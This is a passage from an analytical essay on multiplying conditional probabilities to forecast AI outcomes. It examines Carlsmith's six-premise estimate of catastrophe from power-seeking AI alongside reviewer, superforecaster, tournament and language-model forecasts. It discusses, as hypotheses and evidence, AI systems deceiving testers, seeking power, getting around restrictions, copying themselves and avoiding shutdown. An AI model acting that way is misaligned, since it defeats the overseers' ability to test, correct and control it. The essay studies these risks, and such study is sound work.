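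The last five conditions raise a different problem. If the first five have all happened by 2043, transformative AGI already exists, and a war can no longer prevent it. On that reading, the last five probabilities should be close to 100%, and the answer is 1.1%. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer seem to have meant that the first five probabilities assume a world without major disruptions, and that the last five give the chance of such a world. The chain rule allows this order, but the result leaves out futures in which AI succeeds despite a war. The choice of reading changes the answer by a factor of less than three, so it cannot explain the gap between their estimate and the judges'.

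**Alternative routes.** Most of the conditions are broad enough to cover many technical approaches, but fast learning may be an exception. Each person has to be trained separately, while a company can train an AI system once and run a million copies, so a system that learns slowly might still replace most workers. Sanders replied in an online discussion that the delay comes from putting a system to work, gathering data, training on them and sending it out again with a new plan for what to gather, rather than from the training run itself. This is a good answer for jobs such as managing a company, where the results of a decision can take years to appear, but a weaker one for programming, where a test can show within seconds whether the code works.

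Robots are necessary only because the contest's definition included physical work. An AI system could be dangerous without robots, and even if it cost far more than $25 an hour, because it would have to overpower people only once. So even if every number in the table is right, 0.4% is not an upper limit on the probability of AI catastrophe by 2043.

The charge that forecasters avoid extreme probabilities is the weakest of the three, although it looks strong against a list of ten conditions. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each reported number has moved a fifth of the way from the forecaster's considered view towards 50%. Correcting for this raises 70% to 75% and 90% to 100%, but lowers 16% to 7.5%. The corrected product is about 0.3%, slightly lower than before, so this bias would have made the original estimate too high.

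The third error applies better to what Sanders and Allyn-Feuer asked of their readers. They invited anyone who found the figures pessimistic to substitute their own, and predicted that getting above 10% would be hard. With ten conditions, reaching 10% requires an average probability of about 79% for each, and reaching the most optimistic judge's 45% requires about 92%. Few people will write down ten numbers that high for events in the 2040s, whatever they think of the overall probability, so their reluctance is poor evidence that the judges were wrong.

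### The conditions three years on

The deadline is still 16 years away, and if it passes without transformative AGI, that outcome will be almost as consistent with an estimate of 40% as with one of 0.4%. But the first three conditions can already be judged in part.

The probability of developing the algorithms looks much higher than 60%. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. But an olympiad does not test whether a system can do routine work reliably day after day, which matters for a definition that covers almost all work.

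The evidence on fast learning is more mixed. AI systems went from unreliable arithmetic to research mathematics in a few years, but computers can check the answers in mathematics and programming, so Sanders's slow loop is fastest in those subjects. Progress in them is weak evidence of how quickly a system could learn to run a hospital ward.

The cost condition lowered the estimate most, and its 16% probability now looks too low, because companies have sharply cut the price of running a model of a given ability since 2023. How close they are to $25 an hour depends on the job. If a company spends $100,000 on running a model and gets a result that would have taken a specialist 4,000 hours, or roughly two years, the model has worked for $25 an hour. But the condition covers nearly all jobs, and on a job that needs many attempts and a person to check them, the same model could cost far more than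 an employee.

The evidence on robots, chips and regulation is still mostly inconclusive. The risks of war, pandemic and depression fall slightly with each year that passes without one. For example, if the yearly risk of a derailing war is constant, a 70% chance of avoiding one over 20 years becomes about 75% with 16 years left.

If the first three conditions now have probabilities of 95%, 60% and 50%, and the other seven are unchanged, the product rises from 0.4% to 3%. Even if the first three were certain, the product would be only 10%. That is hard to believe, because it would mean that if AI could already do any intellectual job for less than $25 an hour, there would be only a one in ten chance of building enough robots, chips and power stations over the next 16 years without a disaster getting in the way.

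The original numbers do not imply this, because they were averages. The 60% for robots, for example, covered futures in which the algorithms arrive in 2028, leaving companies 15 years to build the machines, and futures in which the algorithms arrive in 2042. The timing of the first conditions is a hidden factor, like the candidate's strength in the six-stage example, and early success should raise most of the later probabilities. Someone who updates only the first three numbers would be treating the later stages as independent of the earlier ones, like Silver's coin flips. Under that assumption, Trump's chance was still 25% when the markets put it at 74%.

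## Carlsmith's six premises for catastrophe by 2070

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applied the same method to catastrophe two years before Sanders and Allyn-Feuer. Carlsmith estimated about a 5% chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results.

Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, on a team that examined the beliefs behind the organisation's grants. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls that the team wanted to explain its reasoning about AI so that outsiders who did not trust its staff could follow it, and then either agree or point out the mistake.

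The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they understand with reasonable accuracy what they could achieve by gaining and keeping power over people.

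| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Futures left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 650 |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 520 |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 208 |
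| Large-scale harm | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 135 |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 54 |
| Catastrophe | This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 51 |

### Where the numbers came from

The 65% for feasibility is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, informed by expert opinion and other research at Open Philanthropy. He did not argue for it in the report and invited readers to substitute their own figure.

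Carlsmith gave 80% to the premise that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems because he expected many useful tasks to require planning and strategic awareness, or at least to go better with them. The other 20% mainly covers futures in which collections of specialised systems do those tasks instead. An APS system needs advanced capabilities and strategic awareness as well as agentic planning, and people might try to build one and find that something simpler works better. Critics who have since mocked the 80% as the chance that anybody would even try to build AI agents therefore misread the premise. But Carlsmith never said how strong a "strong" incentive has to be.

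Carlsmith gave the premise about alignment difficulty a probability of 40%. Current training methods select systems that score well on some measure, and developers neither control nor fully understand the objectives that result. Carlsmith therefore expected it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances. But developers only need a system that does not seek power in the circumstances it meets. They can limit its abilities, monitor it and train it hard against any power-seeking they observe. A dangerous system also has to look good enough to deploy. It could deceive its testers, but Carlsmith considered this a fairly specific behaviour that testers would be looking for. He added that 50 years is a long time to make progress.

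If alignment is that difficult, systems that are dangerous but tempting to deploy will probably exist, and competing developers will differ in how careful they are. This is the main reason Carlsmith put the probability of large-scale harm at 65%. But he also expected smaller failures to serve as warnings, and he noted that companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

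Damage of $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the permanent disempowerment of humanity. But a world that has allowed this much damage despite earlier warnings is not coping well. Carlsmith settled on a 40% chance of disempowerment given such damage. Whether that is too low depends on how the damage happens. In an economy full of AI systems, many separate failures could add up to $1 trillion even if people contained each one. A single system that did that much damage would be much harder to stop.

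Carlsmith admitted that he had not thought much about the 95% he gave the final premise. The remaining 5% allows for the possibility that a future run by AI systems would turn out well.

### A 5% that moves with mood

Carlsmith repeatedly warned readers that the estimate was unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he put low and high values into all six premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. This range is wide because small changes compound when six probabilities are multiplied. The geometric mean of his six numbers is 61%. A mean of 86% would give a product of 40%, and a mean of 46% would give 1%.

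Two general doubts also influenced Carlsmith's numbers. The whole story struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thought predictions of this type usually turn out wrong. He also knew that most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both doubts "hazily" when choosing his probabilities. This is sensible, but readers cannot tell which premises he adjusted or by how much, so his explicit model contains a hidden adjustment, as Hinton's published range did.

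In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate was now above 10%. He gave no new numbers for the premises, so readers can't check the revision as they could the 2021 calculation. Raising the feasibility premise to 100% would bring the product only to 7.9%, so he had probably also become more pessimistic about at least one later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises don't cover.

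Carlsmith's newest figure, from his November 2025 post about joining Anthropic, is a "double-digit" probability that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building destroys humanity's entire future. This is a direct estimate with no premises and no date. He wrote that working through the most promising plan for making superintelligence safe had made him more pessimistic, but he has not said how this affected his estimates for the six premises.

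### Three premises instead of six

Carlsmith knew Yudkowsky's three objections to multiplying probabilities across many stages, as well as Kaufman's reply. He accepted that all three objections might apply to his own six premises.

Carlsmith called the product of the six probabilities a lower bound, because catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false. Someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. A system that does not meet the APS definition might also seek power. He would have added "a percentage point or two" for such cases. The estimate covers only power-seeking AI, so the risk of catastrophe from people misusing AI systems is additional.

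To test the effect of the list's length, he wrote a version with three premises:

1. APS systems become feasible (65%).
2. Building safe ones is much harder than building dangerous ones that look attractive (35%).
3. The dangerous ones disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is 4.6%. Carlsmith also wrote positive versions of both lists, where each premise is a way for things to go well. For example, the 65% chance that APS systems become feasible becomes a 35% chance that they do not. Humanity avoids this catastrophe if any one of the positive premises is true, and the probability of that is about 95%.

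These versions reveal very little about framing effects, because Carlsmith had already settled on about 5%, tried to make his probabilities consistent, and calculated the probabilities for the positive versions by subtracting the negative ones from 100%. Any bias from the wording would have carried over from one version to the next. Carlsmith himself doubted that the exercise did much to prevent framing effects, because he had grown used to thinking in six premises, though he found the cross-checking somewhat helpful.

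Carlsmith's cross-check, which uses three premises instead of six, left a small inconsistency. Every future in which all six premises hold also satisfies the three, so the three should be at least as probable as the six. His numbers instead give 4.6% for the three and 5.1% for the six. He rounds both to 5%, and the difference is far smaller than his uncertainty. We would expect a gap like this from someone choosing round numbers that come out near 5%. A proper test would randomly assign people to the different versions and compare their answers.

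His other reply to the fallacy is stronger. Someone who uses very few premises, or forecasts the conclusion directly, can overlook how many things have to happen first. A bias in one method does not show that another is better, and some outcomes do require many steps. Bar-Hillel's experiment with red marbles supports him on this, but it does not show how many separate steps an AI catastrophe requires.

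### Reviewers from 0.00002% to 77%

Open Philanthropy asked a number of researchers to review the report, and twelve sets of answers are public. According to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form for these reviews, reviewers had to read the report first and then answer questions, some of which asked for rough probabilities. Ten of them gave numbers that fit Carlsmith's premises (all figures are percentages):

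| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Large-scale harm | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
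| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Nate Soares used the three-premise version and estimated a risk of more than 77%. A second anonymous reviewer put the overall risk below 0.001%, but may have misread some of the premises. The highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest, and the median is about 3%.

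The forecaster Eli Lifland's estimate of 30% is 5.8 times Carlsmith's, mainly because they disagree about disempowerment and alignment difficulty. Lifland's probability is twice as high for disempowerment, 1.9 times as high for alignment difficulty, 1.4 times for large-scale harm and 1.1 times for incentives. If he accepted Carlsmith's numbers for disempowerment and alignment difficulty alone, his estimate would fall to 8%. The two give the same probabilities for feasibility and catastrophe, so the gap does not come from different views about when AI will arrive.

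The two reviewers at 2% show even more clearly why it helps to split the question into premises, because they would have seemed to agree if they had given only direct estimates. Wallace thought APS systems were unlikely by 2070 but would almost certainly cause large-scale harm if alignment proved difficult, while the anonymous reviewer thought nearly the opposite.

The reviewers did not answer independently of Carlsmith, though. Four of the ten gave his 80% for incentives. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) gave Carlsmith's 80%, 40% and 65% for the three premises from incentives to large-scale harm. Reviewers who matched his numbers may simply have found his reasons convincing, but people who see a number before giving their own tend to stay close to it. The true disagreement could therefore be even wider than the table shows.

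In Daniel Kokotajlo's row, the six premise probabilities multiply to 44%, but the stated overall estimate is 65%. With feasibility at 77%, the other five premises would have to average almost 97% to reach that total. Kokotajlo might think that a third of the risk comes from routes outside the premises, or might distrust the product, since Kokotajlo's review raised the multiple-stage fallacy. Unless Kokotajlo can describe the missing routes, at least one of the numbers has to change. The other rows can't show such conflicts, because almost all of their overall figures are just the product of the premise probabilities.

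### Do the same people give high numbers throughout?

General optimism or pessimism about AI does not by itself explain the ten reviewers' answers, since those who gave a higher probability for one premise did not consistently give higher ones for the others. The correlation between alignment difficulty and disempowerment is .81, but only .33 between large-scale harm and disempowerment and .20 between alignment difficulty and large-scale harm. Feasibility correlates negatively with incentives (−.44) and with large-scale harm (−.36).

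Ten people are too few to conclude much more. Without the anonymous reviewer in the table, the correlation of .33 rises to .80 and the correlation of .20 rises to .62. Without Thorstad, the correlation of .81 falls to .68, which with nine people is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to above .9. This correlation is also the largest of the ten among the first five premises, and the largest of ten is likely to look impressive by chance. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that a group of superforecasters later gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith on the first three premises and much lower ones on the last three, which also does not fit a single scale of pessimism.

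Even a real correlation would have two possible explanations. Pessimistic people could give higher estimates for every premise, but people who think AI systems will be very hard to align also have a good reason to expect trouble stopping them later.

Because of this pattern, the combined estimate depends on whether the averaging or the multiplying is done first. Nine reviewers gave all six numbers. Averaging their answers for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own numbers and then averaging the nine products gives 11%. Most of that 11% comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland, whose numbers are high on nearly every premise. Averaging premise by premise mixes parts of their view with parts of other reviewers' views, just as using 48% for every stage mixed the strong candidate with the weak one.

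### Does the framing favour survival?

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. He thought the resulting 77% was still too low, partly because he had not properly corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy. Most of his remaining hope came from the possibility that humanity has more time than he expected.

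He mainly objects that the method makes catastrophe depend on a series of things going wrong, while he thinks survival depends on a series of things going right. Both descriptions are consistent with the arithmetic. The disagreement is about which outcome needs special explanation, and people tend to assign moderate probabilities to whatever they have to explain.

Soares and Carlsmith differ on this because they expect AI to progress differently. Soares expects the power of AI systems to jump as their thinking gets deeper. He argues that a system that understands 90% of what it takes to design a working nanomachine does not get a machine that works 90% as well. Carlsmith replied that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and then improved gradually. If Soares is right, few failures would fall between harmless and unstoppable. Large-scale harm would then almost always mean disempowerment,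 and Carlsmith's 40% estimate for that step would be much too low.

Soares has a point about moderate numbers, but his use of the fallacy is risky. When multiplying his own probabilities gave a result lower than his intuition, he concluded that the multiplication was at fault, and someone who always does this can't learn anything from splitting a question into parts.

Lifland made a related objection with a clearer mechanism. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular AI system will escape control. Lifland thinks they should ask how humanity could reach a point where no developer will deploy such a system. Suppose 20 developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding a disastrous deployment. A reader who pictures only one of them will think of a 5% risk, but if the 20 succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 64%.

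That example probably exaggerates the risk, since developers copy each other's methods and might succeed or fail together. If they always did, the risk would be 5%. But the risk of large-scale harm depends heavily on the number of developers, which is easy to forget when thinking about one system. Carlsmith agreed that a state in which nobody deploys dangerous systems is important, but he resisted building the whole estimate around good outcomes, because the estimate would then have to cover misuse of AI and other dangers outside the report.

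### Thorstad's missing argument

The philosopher David Thorstad's estimate is more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. Nearly all of the difference comes from two premises. He gave alignment difficulty 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%, which together make the product 32,000 times lower. As a reviewer, he wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will seek power because it helps with almost any goal.

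Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the objection. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with several goals might likewise want some power but be unwilling to disempower humanity to get it.

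Defenders usually answer that AI systems will be misaligned and so will lack such scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody should fear it. The standard examples of AI systems with the wrong goals are mild and mostly involve very simple systems. In one, developers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for the right moral reasons. He also argues that formal theorems about power-seeking do not establish the strong claim.

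His distinction between the three claims is good, and it shows how much the 40% for alignment difficulty relies on judgement. The chatbot test is much weaker, because a system's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of how it would act with a difficult task, powerful tools and pressure to succeed. If nobody has established that AI systems will seek catastrophic amounts of power, that is a reason to lower the probability, but it doesn't come close to justifying his figure of one in a thousand. Cutting alignment difficulty from 40% to 10% and keeping Carlsmith's other numbers gives a 1.3% chance of catastrophe.

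### What AI agents can settle

In 2023 the evidence for the later premises was limited. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found many AI systems that followed their instructions literally but not as intended, such as one that learned to drive a boat in circles for points and never finished the race. It found no public examples of AI systems seeking power because of misaligned goals. Hadshar called the overall evidence "concerning but inconclusive", and expected that power-seeking might appear only in systems that pursue goals more consistently. Companies now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so researchers can look for power-seeking in the kind of system Carlsmith's argument is about.

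These agents are most relevant to the feasibility and incentives premises. With 44 years left until 2070, Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility now looks much too low, and his 80% for incentives looks low. Raising both to 100% increases the product of the six probabilities from 5% to 9.9%.

But early arrival also affects the premise about alignment difficulty. Carlsmith's 40% partly reflected the 50 years researchers might have to solve the problem, and Soares too would give humanity much better odds if powerful AI came after 2070. If APS systems arrive within a few years, researchers will have had a small fraction of that time. Raising the 40% to 60%, and treating the first two premises as certain, brings the product of all six to 15%.

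An agent that gets around a restriction to finish its task is evidence for alignment difficulty, especially if it passed its developer's tests beforehand. This evidence is limited, because the premise compares how hard it is to build two kinds of system, and one failure does not show how hard it would be to build a version that respects the restriction. Agents that reliably respect such restrictions, even when breaking them would help, would be evidence against the premise.

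There is hardly any direct evidence about disempowerment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems can't make humanity lose control. That judgement covers present abilities, whereas the premise assumes much stronger systems that have already done $1 trillion in damage. Small failures suggest that large-scale harm is more likely if they reveal a widespread problem, but less likely if they frighten people into fixing it. Carlsmith was counting on such warnings when he kept his estimate for large-scale harm at 65%, so how developers and governments respond to each incident may be better evidence than the incident itself.

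## Superforecasters on the same six premises

Carlsmith's first reviewers knew the subject, but Open Philanthropy had not picked them for their forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, sells forecasts by superforecasters, people picked for their accuracy. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by a cryptocurrency exchange, started a project to have Good Judgment's superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. When the exchange collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding with a $231,000 contract.

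Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, gave their own probabilities for the six premises in September 2022. At this stage they worked alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other's reasoning and other superforecasters could join in. It reopened the questions for a last round of updates in May 2023. All the superforecasters' figures below are medians, except for the products (everything is in percent):

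| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65 | 67.5 | 80 |
| Incentives | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Large-scale harm | 65 | 30 | 25 |
| Disempowerment | 40 | 13.5 | 5 |
| Catastrophe | 95 | 76.5 | 40 |
| *Product of the six figures* | 5.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| *Overall estimate as stated* | 5 | 0.3 | 1 |

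The superforecasters' final figures for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. With the fourth premise included, the forecasts are close. The superforecasters put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070 at about 10%, and Carlsmith put it at 14%. They disagree most about whether such damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith gave a 40% chance and the superforecasters gave 5%.

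The superforecasters also gave only a 40% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith reasonably regards this as largely a question of ethics, since a good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't give someone special authority on whether a future run by AI systems would be bad. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their six probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%.

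Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. In the first round, the overall estimates ranged from practically zero to 15%. The ten AI experts had a median of 0.15%, and the eight others who gave a number had a median of 0.35%, so AI expertise was not associated with higher estimates in this small group.

### Why the medians don't multiply

The final 1% is five times the product of the six medians. This looks like a mistake, but it can happen when every forecaster is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people judge two premises:

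| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise, given the first | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Ben | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Cleo | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| *Median* | 10% | 10% | 5% |

The two medians multiply to 1%, but the median of the forecasters' products is 5%. Ana and Ben each gave one high number, and neither is the median for its premise. If Cleo had given 50% to both premises, the medians would multiply to 25%, and the median of the products would still be 5%.

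Multiplying the premise probabilities can therefore give a figure higher or lower than the overall estimate, and Good Judgment's project produced both results. In the first round, the product of the six median probabilities was 0.9%, three times the median overall estimate. Twenty of the 21 forecasters gave probabilities for all six premises, and the median of their individual products was 0.14%, which is below the median overall estimate.

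The stated 1% summarizes what these people thought better than the product of medians, which may not match anyone's forecast. The 1% still depends on using the median rather than the mean. The mean of the first-round overall estimates is 2.6%, about ten times their median, because a few people gave 5% or more.

### Direct answers against products

In its survey, Good Judgment described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked forecasters whether the product of their six numbers differed from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. The earlier reviewers had not been asked this question, which offered a way to test Yudkowsky's complaint on people who forecast well.

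The public table of forecasts has no column for the answers, but it lists each person's overall estimate next to their probabilities for the six premises. Of the 18 people who gave an overall estimate, 13 gave the product of their six probabilities, apart from rounding. These 13 evidently multiplied, so their overall estimates are not evidence of what they would have said without multiplying.

Two of the other five forecasters gave overall estimates inconsistent with their premises, since the overall question was about all six premises being true. One forecaster's premises multiply to 0.007%, but the overall estimate is 5%. Another's multiply to 0.4%, but the overall estimate is 15%. Both overall estimates match the forecaster's figure for disempowerment, so a likely explanation is that these two people read that premise as a question about the world in general and forgot the conditions.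 A third person, whose premises multiply to 0.0002%, put the overall risk at "20% or around 0%".

In all three cases, the product is far below the direct estimate, as Yudkowsky would predict. But one other forecaster had a product of 16% and a direct estimate of 12%. This is too little evidence to show that the format biased the group, particularly if dropped conditions explain the two biggest numerical gaps.

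### Different dates and definitions

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI without using Carlsmith's premises. The final medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that humanity will go extinct or lose much of its potential by 2200 because it lost control of AGI.

The superforecasters gave the feasibility premise 80%, but gave only 40% to AGI existing by the same deadline. Someone could hold both views because the premise requires less. APS systems need only be possible and affordable to build, even if nobody has built one, and they need to beat the best humans at only some of the tasks that bring power. Carlsmith left open whether these differences in definition justify a gap that wide.

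The 6% also doesn't contradict the 1%. Multiplying it by the 40% probability of AGI gives 2.4%, and this figure covers 130 more years and ways of losing control that the six premises leave out. The extra years probably matter most. In a separate survey, superforecasters who assumed AGI by 2070 put human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so two thirds of the risk they estimated falls between 2100 and 2200.

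### A tournament about extinction

That survey followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group Tetlock helped to found, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various dangers. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good explanations. These were the median forecasts of harm from AI by 2100:

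| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.38% | 3% |

After months in which each side could try to persuade the other, the experts' figure for extinction was still eight times as high.

One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's account of the Good Judgment results, said that "barely any arguing happened" in his group and thought most superforecasters had never engaged with the arguments in depth. Another complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions. A third recalled a teammate who believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Others remembered good discussions in the later stages, so the quality of discussion probably varied a lot between teams.

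The organisers could not reward accurate forecasts about 2100, so for long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best also gave lower estimates of risk. This would support the lower estimates if people who are good at predicting their colleagues are also good at predicting the future. But the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had talked to for years.

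Both groups may also have had trouble with the probability scale. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the researchers changed how they asked for it. Tournament participants presumably answered more carefully, but their background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%. Selection also matters, because about 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

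### Eight weeks of argument

If shallow discussion had caused the disagreement, longer discussion should have reduced it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested this in spring 2023 with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. The participants read, wrote and talked by video over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

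The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

Despite these differences, both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI (extinction, or a large fall in population or wellbeing) over the next thousand years, with the sceptics at 30% and the worried group at 40%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, as it was in the Good Judgment forecasts.

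They also disagreed about how to reason. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics distrusted multi-step theoretical arguments and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived and, like Soares, thought that survival requires many things to go right.

The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap of more than 20 percentage points by about one point.

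### How far to defer

Superforecasters are trusted because they have forecast other things accurately, a skill that may or may not carry over to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well.

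The experts may have a better record than the superforecasters on AI itself. Superforecasters expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million and the experts expected $65 million, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, seems to have already cost about $60 million. Scott Alexander writes more generally in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. Early examples like this call for a little caution, because events can refute a forecast of slow progress long before its deadline but can't refute a forecast of fast progress until the deadline passes.

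The superforecasters and experts tied on 38 near-term questions, which removes the main reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3% but gives no reason to prefer the 3%. Someone with no view of their own might reasonably average the two and get 1.7%. The near-term questions also concern how fast AI improves, whereas the main disagreement between Good Judgment's superforecasters and Carlsmith was about whether people could contain a disaster, which no question that resolved by 2025 tests.

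The low estimates still depend partly on how fast superforecasters expect AI to advance. In the post-tournament survey, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. If they have underestimated the pace of AI, their own reasoning implies a higher risk.

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not changed his mind, and he was unsure how much weight to give their estimates alone on a question so unlike the ones they usually forecast. But he admitted that he would have become more confident if their estimates had been higher than his, so he had to become less confident when they were lower. This reasoning seems right, and it applies equally to sceptics who learn that most AI experts are more worried than they are.

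### Language models as forecasters

Gathering these human forecasts took months, whereas a language model can produce a p(doom) in seconds. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question had a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of them gave answers between 0% and 70%.

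The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect their training data, which includes published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, researchers, forecasters or the like. If the 241 models learned from much the same text, their answers are not independent. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% among the cheapest to 13% among the most expensive. More capable models could be estimating the risk more accurately, or the difference could come from how companies train them. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates.

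The models are also less consistent than a formula. Kauk asked each question five times, and only about half of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and settings, while the rest was chance. Averaging the five answers raised the proportion from lasting differences to 85%. As with Goldberg's psychologists, averaging reduces the noise but not any error the answers have in common.

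Such numbers would deserve more weight if AI systems forecast other things well, and in 2026 people disagreed about whether they do. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's ongoing test. The leading system breaks each question into sub-questions, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. Earlier in the year, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November.

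Good Judgment, whose business depends on human forecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from superforecasters working largely alone, although they do better in teams. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer systems and the superforecasters had answered none of the same questions. The institute has to compare them by adjusting for how hard each set of questions was, and it concedes that this adjustment gets less reliable with time.

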